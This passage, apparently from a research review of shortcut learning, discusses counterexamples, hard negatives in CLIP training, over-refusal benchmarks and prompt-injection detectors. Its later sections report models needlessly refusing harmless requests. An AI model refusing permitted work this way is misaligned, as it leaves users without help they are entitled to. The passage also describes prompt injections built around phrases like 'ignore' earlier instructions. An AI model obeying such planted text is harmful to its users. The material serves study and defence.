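The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models could learn it without any. For RoBERTa, the difficulty of the shortcut alone predicted the result almost as well as the ratio of the two difficulties did. This may be because the 20 datasets cover only three grammatical phenomena, so the difficulty of the target may not have varied enough to show its effect.

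These correlations don't prove that extractability causes the preference. To test that, researchers would have to make a feature easier or harder to extract before fine-tuning and see whether the number of counterexamples the model needs changes. *MultiContrievers* (2024), which applies the same measure to search models, cites earlier work that found another correlation: how extractable gender was from a language model predicted how biased the model was when classifying biographies.

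### Shortcuts that are often wrong

Lovering and colleagues assumed that the target feature is always right. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* examines the case where both features are sometimes wrong. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it points to the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can use it).

In one experiment with 3,200 training examples, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time, so the shortcut was wrong for about 480 examples. But the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong, and the network still relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. Adding layers increased this bias.

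Linear models showed little bias. The two-feature model, also linear, became a keyword matcher, but its two features always agreed in the first round of training. Here the features sometimes disagreed, which probably gave the linear models enough information to weight them correctly.

A developer can make a shortcut less available instead of adding counterexamples. The paper tests this on photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all improved accuracy on birds with a misleading background.

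### Reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tests whether extractability also matters when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding it for positive text if the target feature was present and negative text if it was absent. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

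When the targets were easiest to extract, GPT-2 earned high rewards on counterexamples even with none in its training data. For harder targets, counterexamples had to make up 1% of the training data in a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task based on counting spaces.

Some test prompts had the target feature but not the spurious one. These prompts resemble hard positives, and none appeared in training. More counterexamples clearly improved results on them in the rating task but not in most of the other tasks. The model may have learned to write negative text for the counterexamples without learning when to write positive text. When half of the training prompts in the space-counting task were counterexamples, the model's rewards fell sharply even on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text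 every time. Lovering and colleagues' number networks also failed on sequences with only the target feature. Training on only one kind of counterexample can therefore discourage a shortcut without teaching the intended rule.

### Feature strength

More recent experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, compared 37 features of text. In one contest, all the training passages in one class were Spanish code and all those in the other were English prose. After fine-tuning, the model sorted Spanish prose and English code by language, ignoring whether they were code. The experimenters ran contests like this for 663 pairs of features and gave each feature a score, called its strength, so that

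$$D(F,G) \approx s_F - s_G$$

Here $D(F,G)$ is how strongly the model prefers feature $F$ to feature $G$ on passages where they disagree, measured in log-odds, and $s_F$ and $s_G$ are the features' strength scores. Like chess ratings, the scores can be compared to predict which of two features the model will prefer. When the experimenters left one pair out of the calculation, the scores predicted the preferred feature in that pair 92.4% of the time. Language was one of the strongest features, while lying and flattery were among the weakest.

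To teach the model the weaker feature, the experimenters added a third combination to the training data, such as English code with the same label as Spanish code. The model then also handled the fourth combination, Spanish prose, correctly in 69% of pairs. It regularly failed when the features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7, so a large supply of one kind of counterexample was not always enough.

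A single score per feature also fails to predict some results. The model learned mood when one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hesitant, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the classes were confident, sad passages and hesitant, happy ones. When two features had nearly equal strengths, about 40% of training runs produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label.

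The experimenters also measured how much each feature changed the model's internal activations. The size of this change predicted the preferences of simple linear classifiers trained on those activations much better than it predicted the fine-tuned model's preferences. Lovering and colleagues' measure may avoid part of this problem because it trains the whole model to detect each feature. The Qwen work was exploratory, and its lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions was wrong.

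The same ambiguity can arise when a model learns how to act. Suppose a developer trains a model to hack when instructed to, but the instruction appears only in cybersecurity exercises. The model could learn to obey the instruction, or to hack whenever the code looks vulnerable. Exercises without the instruction, in which the model gets no reward for hacking, would be counterexamples to the second rule.

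### The number, share and choice of counterexamples

Most of these experiments varied the share of counterexamples in a dataset of fixed size, so they don't show whether the share or the number matters. A share of 0.1% meant 2 counterexamples in Lovering and colleagues' grammar datasets, 10 in MSGS, 200 in the number sequences and about 400 in Min and colleagues' entailment data. In the Qwen experiments, which separated the two, the number mattered.

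The share of counterexamples may matter more in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a neural network trained on data with misleading correlations. When the researchers reversed those correlations in the test, accuracy was about 25%, and increasing the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not improve it. That increase should have multiplied the number of any counterexamples by 64 without changing their share. One possible reason for the difference is that examples that fit a shortcut perfectly soon stop affecting a model, while less consistent data keep strengthening its reliance on the shortcut.

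The researchers addressed this by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant ways. They picked each tie's winner at random, so a model can't predict the winner from those differences. With ties making up 25% of the training set, accuracy on the reversed test rose to about 70% once the set reached 32,000 pairs.

They also trained Llama-3.2-1B to choose hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better hotel, but irrelevant details such as the street number and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with these features in training. The table shows accuracy on test data that kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

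| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Since the number of ties was the same in the last two rows, the choice of ties accounts for the 10-point difference on the reversed test. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out how much each tie should help. For a model that scores responses by adding up weighted features, the gradient from a tie is

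$$g = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

where $d$ is the difference in irrelevant features, $m$ is how strongly the model currently prefers one response to the other, and $\beta$ is a constant of the training method. The function $\tanh$ is zero at zero and levels off at 1. If the model has no preference, the tie teaches it nothing. For a given size of $d$, a preference of 2 produces a push about 15 times as large as a preference of 0.1.

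Moya and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the ties on which the model's preference is strongest, much as developers mine hard negatives from a model's own mistakes. Their selection methods needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on irrelevant features by about the same amount. The theory covers only small additions to the training data. Under it, some ties can make the problem worse, because the model also relearns its other weights as it adjusts to them.

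### Whether more pretraining removes the need

In MSGS, models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples, and in some tasks they needed none. But ambiguous data don't identify the rule the developer intended, so pretraining can only make the model more likely to guess it. A strong preference for the usual meaning of a task becomes a disadvantage when the developer wants something else.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3 with a version trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 ambiguous examples. In some tests the intended rule was the dataset's usual label, such as entailment, and in others it was an alternative feature, such as word overlap or length. The table shows how often each model followed the intended rule when the label and the feature disagreed, so 50%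 means no preference.

| Intended rule | Added to the prompt | GPT-3 | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual label | Nothing | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Usual label | An instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Usual label | Examples that rule out the alternative | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Alternative feature | Nothing | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Alternative feature | An instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Alternative feature | Examples that rule out the usual label | 65.5% | 51.6% |

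The instruction-trained version was better at inferring the usual rule, but examples were less effective at switching it to an alternative. For this version, an instruction worked slightly better than counterexamples, so a clear description of the task can replace some of them. The instruction had little effect on the original GPT-3. Both models are old, and examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so the figures may not apply to fine-tuning or to current models.

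Larger models can still learn shortcuts in fine-tuning. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples supported a shortcut, such as an irrelevant date that appeared in all the right answers. The higher share often reduced accuracy, especially when the right answer in those examples was always "no answer", but in some mathematics tasks it made little difference or helped. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust overall, but the researchers considered the evidence inconclusive.

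Written reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the problem either, although Yuan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it might help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tested models trained with a clue that agreed with the answer in every example, such as an intermediate value the model could copy from its own reasoning. When the clue stopped agreeing with the answer, models that reasoned in one continuous text usually followed the clue. A recursive model that could not see the clue while working out the answer remained accurate.

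## Image and text models: captions with the right words and the wrong meaning

CLIP learns to match pictures with captions collected from the web. This data contains few counterexamples to keyword matching, because hardly anyone captions a picture "the grass eats the horse".

At each training step, CLIP takes a batch of $N$ pictures with their $N$ captions and computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$. For each matching pair, it applies the contrastive loss in both directions:

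$$-\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ji}/\tau}}$$

The left-hand term compares the picture with all the captions, and the right-hand term compares the caption with all the pictures.

If "the horse eats the grass" shares a batch with captions about a birthday cake, a bus and a tennis match, a model can find the right caption by recognising a horse. A bag-of-words text encoder, which ignores word order, can bring the loss close to zero. But if the batch also contained "the grass eats the horse", this encoder would give both captions the same embedding. The right caption's share could not exceed one half, so the left-hand term could not fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The model would have to use word order to reduce the loss further.

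### The ARO test and NegCLIP

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a test of attribution, relation and order with more than 50,000 cases. In the relation test, a model is given a picture and chooses between a caption such as "the dog is behind the tree" and the same caption with the nouns swapped. The attribution test swaps the adjectives, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". In the two order tests, the model has to pick the original caption over four shuffled versions.

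Most models did little better than guessing on relations. BLIP, another image-text model, gave the caption "the grass is eating the horse" an 81% probability for a picture of a horse eating grass.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary search tests would reveal the problem. They used COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and shuffled all the words in every caption. CLIP ranked the right picture first, out of 5,000, for 30.1% of the original captions and 20.5% of the shuffled ones, compared with 0.02% for guessing. CLIP lost about a third of its correct matches, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues are too generous when they call the losses in these experiments marginal. But a model can clearly get a respectable score from the words alone, whatever their order.

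Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds counterexamples to the batch. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption. For example, it might swap the animals in a caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water. Each picture is then compared with $2N$ captions instead of $N$. The right-hand term of the loss leaves out the swapped captions because no picture matches them. The researchers also added similar pictures and their captions to each batch.

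They fine-tuned CLIP in this way on COCO and trained a control model on COCO without the hard negatives. Guessing gives 50% on the first two tests in the table and 20% on the next two.

| Test | CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 59% | 50% | 91% |
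| Naming the object, ImageNet | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Finding the right picture, COCO | 30% | 42% | 41% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at recognising the right word order, which fits the idea that ordinary batches don't train it to attend to word order. Hard negatives more than reversed that decline but lowered the ImageNet score by 2 points. The control doesn't separate the effect of the swapped captions from that of the similar pictures.

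The 81% for relations is an average over 48 relations that gives rare and common ones equal weight. NegCLIP scored 50% on both "to the left of" and "to the right of", which together make up 65% of the test cases. If every case counted equally, its accuracy would be at most about 68%.

Among the other spatial relations, NegCLIP's accuracy on "in front of" was 75%, up from CLIP's 54%, but its accuracy on "behind" was 29%, down from 56%. The control model changed in the same directions, so the hard negatives were probably not the cause. One possible explanation is that COCO's captions taught both models to prefer captions that mention the foreground object first, whatever the relation.

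### False captions that read oddly

A model could reject a caption that says grass is eating a horse without looking at the picture, because grass doesn't eat horses. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model could do on ARO and two similar collections without the pictures, using two programs that read only text. One, called Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar.

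On nine of the ten tests, one of these programs beat all 17 versions of CLIP that the researchers tried. Vera scored 82.6% on ARO's attribute test, compared with 63.4% for the best CLIP model and 71% for NegCLIP. On the COCO word-order test, the grammar checker scored 74.3% and the best CLIP model 44.9%. NegCLIP's 86% on that test could therefore come largely from recognising badly formed sentences. The search model trained on generated passages learned a similar shortcut, which was to recognise their style.

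Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these clues:

1. ChatGPT rewrites a COCO caption by replacing, swapping or adding an object, a description or a relation. The prompt asks for a fluent sentence that makes sense.
2. People compare each new caption with the picture and remove false negatives. If "a man and a child" becomes "a man and a girl", for example, the new caption may still be correct.
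3. A program measures how much more plausible and more grammatical the right caption is than the wrong one. It places the pairs on a grid according to these two gaps, then discards pairs at random until every cell has as many as the cell with the opposite gaps.

After the last step, the wrong caption is the more plausible of the two in half the pairs. Both text-only programs scored about 50% on the 7,512 remaining pairs, the same as guessing.

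The researchers then measured how much of the benefit of hard negatives remained. They trained models on false captions made by the older, rule-based methods and tested them on both kinds of false caption. All the captions came from COCO, and the baseline was again CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives.

| Kind of false caption in training and test | Older method, without and with hard negatives | SugarCrepe, without and with hard negatives |
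|---|---|---|
| One word or phrase replaced | 77.1%, 94.5% | 84.8%, 88.3% |
| Two words or phrases swapped | 68.8%, 94.5% | 70.8%, 76.2% |

About a fifth of the gain remained in both rows, and about a quarter remained for models trained from scratch. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to models learning the telltale signs of false captions. Some of it may also have come from using the same program to write the false captions for both training and test.

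Comparing NegCLIP with the original CLIP also overstates the effect of hard negatives. Averaged over SugarCrepe's three groups, CLIP scored 73.0%, CLIP fine-tuned on ordinary COCO captions scored 80.4%, and the published NegCLIP scored 82.7%. Fine-tuning on ordinary captions therefore accounts for more than three quarters of NegCLIP's improvement.

SugarCrepe controls for only two kinds of clue, and its makers acknowledge that others may remain. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) later examined 17 of these benchmarks for bias, including SugarCrepe.

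Training on carefully made false captions can help a model catch similar errors but improve it much less on other tests. In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) generated true and false captions from detailed annotations of each scene. They chose replacement words that appeared about as often in true captions as in false ones, so that the words alone wouldn't reveal which captions were false. They then trained two older models, ViLBERT and VisualBERT, to judge whether a caption was true. On a test of the same kinds of error, written by people, accuracy rose from 48% to 66% for ViLBERT and 68% for VisualBERT. On VALSE, a separate test of language understanding where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose only from 49% to 53% for ViLBERT and from 48% to 54% for VisualBERT.

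### Rejecting correct rewordings

If every altered caption in training is wrong, a model can learn to reject any altered caption, even a correct one. BERT made a similar mistake when all the passive sentences in its added training data were labeled "not entailed".

Kamath and colleagues tested for this by adding a hard positive to each pair of captions. For example, one picture has the original caption "fabric on black table", the hard negative "fabric on white table" and the hard positive "fabric on ebony table". For swaps, the hard positive changes the order of the two objects in the caption but keeps each description with the right object. The test has 27,443 replacements and 28,748 swaps. A model succeeds only if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one.

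Kamath and colleagues tested CLIP and seven models fine-tuned from it with hard negatives. The table includes two of the seven, NegCLIP and DAC-LLM, whose training also used several machine-written captions for each picture. The next three rows show models they trained themselves.

| Model | Replacements, without and with the hard positive | Swaps, without and with the hard positive |
|---|---|---|
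| CLIP | 61.6%, 46.8% | 60.5%, 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6%, 52.1% | 70.9%, 56.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6%, 48.9% | 72.0%, 61.1% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9%, 55.7% | 74.3%, 60.5% |
| Hard positives only | 58.5%, 49.8% | 64.1%, 51.2% |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0%, 58.0% | 73.2%, 61.1% |
| Guessing | 50.0%, 33.3% | 50.0%, 33.3% |
| People | 97%, 97% | 100%, 100% |

DAC-LLM had the largest drop, 38.7 points. Its average similarity score was 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the hard negatives and 0.131 for the hard positives, so rewording a caption without changing its meaning lowered the score slightly more than changing the meaning did. Its scores for correct captions were much lower than CLIP's average of 0.234. Developers often use such scores to filter training data, so lower scores overall could cause them to discard good captions.

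Part of each drop comes from the third caption, which makes the test harder for any model and lowers the accuracy of random guessing by 16.7 points. DAC-LLM still scored 2.1 points above CLIP on the harder test, and 11 of the 14 scores for the seven fine-tuned models were above CLIP's. Training with hard negatives usually improved the models, but by much less than the two-caption test suggested.

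Brittleness, a second and more direct measure of the damage, is the share of cases in which a model ranks the wrong caption between the two correct ones. On replacements, brittleness was 23.2% for CLIP and 40.1% for DAC-LLM. But NegCLIP, which learned from swaps, was slightly less brittle than CLIP on replacements (21.5%) and more brittle on swaps (26.4%, compared with 21.7% for CLIP). The harm therefore depends on the kind of hard negatives used in training.

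To reduce this brittleness, Kamath and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 reword each of COCO's 591,753 training captions without changing its meaning. They fine-tuned CLIP on the original captions, these hard positives and an equal number of hard negatives, 1,775,259 captions in all. Compared with using hard negatives alone, this lowered brittleness from 21.0% to 16.9% on replacements and from 25.1% to 22.9% on swaps. Accuracy on the three-caption test rose by 2.3 points for replacements and 0.6 for swaps. When the test had no hard positives, accuracy on replacements fell by 4.9 points, perhaps because the model could no longer reject a caption just for looking altered.

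A model needs both kinds of example. If it trains on hard positives alone, it can learn that small changes never matter. Accuracy on the three-caption replacement test was only 49.8% with hard positives alone, 55.5% with hard negatives added at a quarter of their normal weight, and 58.0% with them at full weight.

The rewordings also have to match the changes the model will face. A model trained only on swapped examples scored 51.6% on replacements with the hard positive, and one trained only on replacements scored 55.6% on swaps. Both did worse than the model trained on hard negatives of both kinds. Adding looser paraphrases to the training of an earlier model, SVLC, hardly changed its three-caption accuracy on replacements and lowered it from 61.6% to 45.4% on swaps.

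### Captions with "not"

Negation is a hard case for keyword matching because one word can reverse a caption's meaning. CLIP-style models give "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" almost the same embedding, according to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Web captions rarely describe what a picture doesn't show, so training data seldom includes both versions of a caption. The problem also affects larger versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a related model trained with a different loss.

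Training on negated captions as hard negatives can create a new shortcut. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captions made false by adding "no" or "not", and its accuracy on such captions rose from 61.2% to 99.5%. Its accuracy on SugarCrepe captions with an added object or description, which also test whether something is in the picture, rose only from 85.6% to 85.8%. The model had probably learned that a caption containing "not" is wrong. SugarCrepe leaves out negation for this reason.

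A fairer test would also include correct captions that contain "not", such as "a dog not on the grass" for a dog on a sofa. Even then, a model could succeed at a search for that caption just by finding a dog. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* warns that ordinary search scores don't distinguish this kind of matching from an understanding of negation. It also reports that some models collapsed after fine-tuning on synthetic negated captions and began to return pictures unrelated to the query.

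It is less clear whether the embeddings lack the necessary information or the comparison between them fails to use it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failure to how CLIP matches pictures with text, not to the picture or text embeddings themselves. This would resemble Min and colleagues' conclusion that BERT could represent who did what to whom but didn't use that information. Negation may be a different problem, because the text embeddings of a caption and its negated version are nearly the same.

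### Which word to change

A caption can be turned into many hard negatives, and most methods let a program or a language model choose which word to change. *Concrete Jungle* argues for changing concrete words, or words for things people can perceive. Replacing "fire hydrant" visibly changes the picture a caption describes, while replacing a word for the picture's mood or style may hardly change it.

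The researchers used published ratings of how concrete words are to choose a word from each COCO caption. The language model Qwen3-32B then replaced that word, and an image generator altered the picture to fit the new caption. The researchers made three datasets, one favouring concrete words, one favouring abstract words and one choosing words at random, and fine-tuned CLIP on each. With the ordinary contrastive loss, CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe was 81.7% with the concrete-word dataset, 78.0% with the abstract-word dataset and 78.3% with the random one.

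The most useful negatives were not the hardest ones. A separate, stronger image-text model picked the right caption 92% of the time when the changed word was concrete and 84% when it was abstract. Some abstract changes may have been so slight that the altered caption still fitted the picture, making it a false negative.

*Concrete Jungle* also found that the hard negatives had little influence, supplying less than 20% of the push away from wrong answers in a batch of 1,024. In a batch of 256 they supplied more than 32%, but the smaller batch made the finished model worse. Rather than shrink the batch, the researchers added a margin to each hard negative's score, ranging from −2 for the most abstract words to 2 for the most concrete. A margin of 2 multiplies a negative's weight in the sum by about 7.4, and a margin of −2 divides it by the same amount.

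With this new loss, the choice of word mattered much less. SugarCrepe accuracy was 83.0% with concrete words and 82.9% with abstract ones. Averaged over all tests of this kind, the advantage of concrete words shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, and a fixed margin of 1 did almost as well as the variable one. How much a hard negative counts in the loss may therefore matter more than which word it changes.

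The finished model, Slipform, averaged 40.8 on general tasks such as recognising objects and finding pictures, slightly below the 42.2 of the model trained on abstract words with the ordinary loss but above the original CLIP's 38.5. Training with hard negatives doesn't have to lower general performance. Wei and colleagues used written hard negatives in training on 147 million pictures and averaged 58.6% over 38 general test sets, compared with 55.9% for ordinary training on the same pictures. They had also improved the captions, so the gain can't be attributed to the hard negatives alone.

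### How newer models score

*Concrete Jungle* compares Slipform with several earlier models. On SugarCrepe++, a model also has to recognise a correct rewording. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test in which two pictures have two captions with the same words in a different order. The table gives separate scores for choosing the right caption for both pictures and the right picture for both captions. Guessing gives 25% on each.

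| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | Winoground, choosing captions | Winoground, choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.4% | 59.4% | 29.0% | 9.0% |
| NegCLIP | 82.5% | 62.8% | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| CE-CLIP | 85.3% | 47.7% | 18.5% | 11.3% |
| DeGLA | 89.2% | 62.8% | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Slipform | 83.0% | 66.2% | 31.0% | 10.3% |

CE-CLIP scored 10 points higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe but 12 points lower on SugarCrepe++. We would expect this if a model rejects correct rewordings along with false captions. DeGLA scored highest on SugarCrepe by a wide margin, and Slipform scored highest on SugarCrepe++.

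None of the models did well on Winoground. A bag-of-words encoder would choose the same picture for both captions, which counts as a failure, so it would score 0% at choosing pictures. The models' scores of 9% to 11% are closer to that than to chance. Some items also require common sense or contain pictures that are hard to make out, so word order isn't the only difficulty.

Slipform starts from a small version of CLIP with about 150 million parameters, but using a larger model did not solve the problem in Hsieh and colleagues' tests. The largest model they tried, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 96.7% when a false caption replaced an object, compared with 90.9% for the small CLIP. When the false caption swapped two objects, the largest model scored 62.2% and the small CLIP 61.4%, while people scored 99%. These results apply to models that embed pictures and captions separately. Neither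 Hsieh and colleagues nor Kamath and colleagues tested chat assistants that process a picture and a question together.

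## Safety filters that react to words instead of intent

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and many also put a separate filter in front of the model to catch dangerous input. Both learn from examples of harmful and harmless text. If every training prompt containing "kill" or "bomb" is harmful, the word alone predicts the label and is much easier to detect than the intent of a whole sentence. The model may then refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a running program. Harmless prompts like this one are the hard negatives that the training data lacks.

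### Paired prompts in XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, with 25 prompts for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games and questions about history. The researchers also changed the prompts slightly to make 200 harmful ones, for example by replacing killing a Python process with killing a person. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful prompts but fails all the harmless ones.

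The table shows how often each model refused. In a partial refusal, the model might object to "killing time" at an airport but still suggest ways to do it. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

| Model | Harmless prompts, full and partial refusals | Harmful prompts, full and partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0%, 21.6% | 99.5%, 0.5% |
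| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0%, 15.6% | 97.5%, 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8%, 0.8% | 23.5%, 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6%, 9.2% | 87.5%, 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4%, 2.0% | 97.5%, 2.0% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe settings such as games and sports. Most of GPT-4's refusals were to questions about the private details of fictional characters.

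Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. They suspect that "killing" appeared mostly in harmful contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check because the training data are not public. The results suggest that this oversensitivity explains only part of the behavior. The paired harmless and harmful prompts share most of their words, so a model that only matched keywords would refuse both at similar rates, but Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and 99.5% of the harmful ones. Removing the system prompt also cut full refusals of harmless prompts by more than half without any retraining, so some of those refusals came from general caution, or a low threshold for refusing.

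### Newer tests of needless refusal

XSTest soon became too easy for some models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts. The paper's own test has 80,000 prompts. A language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one as five milder versions, and three other models voted on which versions were harmless. The researchers also selected a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

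Across 32 models, those that refused more of the hard set also tended to refuse more of a separate set of harmful prompts (rank correlation 0.89). Refusals on the hard set fell from 57% to 13% between the first and last versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Hard-set refusals also fell across the 70B Llama models, from 96% for Llama 2 to 38% for Llama 3 and 3% for Llama 3.1.

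Choosing prompts that models had already refused inflates those models' refusal rates. It probably also concentrates labelling errors, since models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt that the judges passed by mistake than a truly harmless one. Mining hard negatives concentrates false negatives in the same way. One OR-Bench prompt asks for legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered, which could come from someone worried about burglars or someone hiding money from a court.

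For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write prompts that only sound dangerous and another judge whether they were actually dangerous. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a pool refused it, and human annotators checked the 1,100 prompts in the test set. Of the 29 models they tested, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. Model size made no consistent difference. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied with 78%, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 56%.

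Newer models have replaced all of these, but the problem remains. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that several models refuse far more harmless prompts on XSTest than on OR-Bench, and takes this as a sign that surface wording can still trigger refusals. The two tests also differ in topics and in how their makers wrote the prompts, so wording may not be the only reason for the gap.

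A model can learn to refuse harmless questions because of ordinary phrases that happened to accompany harmful requests in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from harmful training prompts. In the models' internal representations, the harmless questions they refused were closer to the remaining text than the ones they answered were.

### Training on alarming but harmless prompts

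Zhang and colleagues also tested a fix. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 FalseReject examples (about 10% of the combined data). The table shows how often two of the models flatly refused harmless prompts and how often they fully complied with harmful ones from the Sorry-Bench test.

| Model | Refusals on FalseReject, without and with the added examples | Refusals on OR-Bench's hard set, without and with | Harmful prompts answered in full, without and with |
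|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.5%, 0.8% | 46.7%, 22.5% | 8.2%, 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.6%, 1.2% | 55.4%, 35.3% | 5.3%, 4.4% |

The added examples eliminated at least 97% of the needless refusals on prompts from the same source, but only 52% and 36% of those on OR-Bench. They did not make the models answer harmful prompts more often.

However, these scores don't show that the models learned to recognise intent. The answers in the FalseReject training data separate the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, help with the safe one and warn about the unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues count such a partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that always gave one would score perfectly on both.

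In another experiment, Llama 3 8B trained only on general reasoning examples safely handled 17% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench set. Adding FalseReject prompts with reasoned answers raised this to 100%, although the added prompts were all harmless. Harmless prompts containing alarming words would not by themselves make a model more careful with harmful requests, so the style of the answers is the more likely cause.

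### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will process, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Developers screen for such text with detectors. Many known attacks tell the model to "ignore" its earlier instructions, so a detector can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of an attack. It may then flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

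In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject to test for this problem. They compared how common each word was in attacks and in ordinary text, then had a language model and three human evaluators narrow the list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless inputs, each containing one, two or three of these words. The table shows the accuracy of several detectors and of GPT-4o prompted to do the same job. InjecGuard is the detector Li and Liu trained.

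| Detector | Harmless inputs with trigger words | Other harmless inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged almost every input with a trigger word but also flagged 73% of the other harmless inputs, so trigger words explain only part of its errors. The link to trigger words is clearer in ProtectAI v2, whose accuracy was 86% on other harmless inputs, 76% on inputs with one trigger word and about 47% on those with two or three. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms but missed most of the attacks.

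To reduce false alarms in their detector, Li and Liu trained it on ordinary data and then gave it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single word is an attack, so any entry it flagged was a trigger. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing these triggers, and Li and Liu added the sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

| Sentences generated | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless inputs | Attacks missed |
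|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 19.5% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 28.9% |

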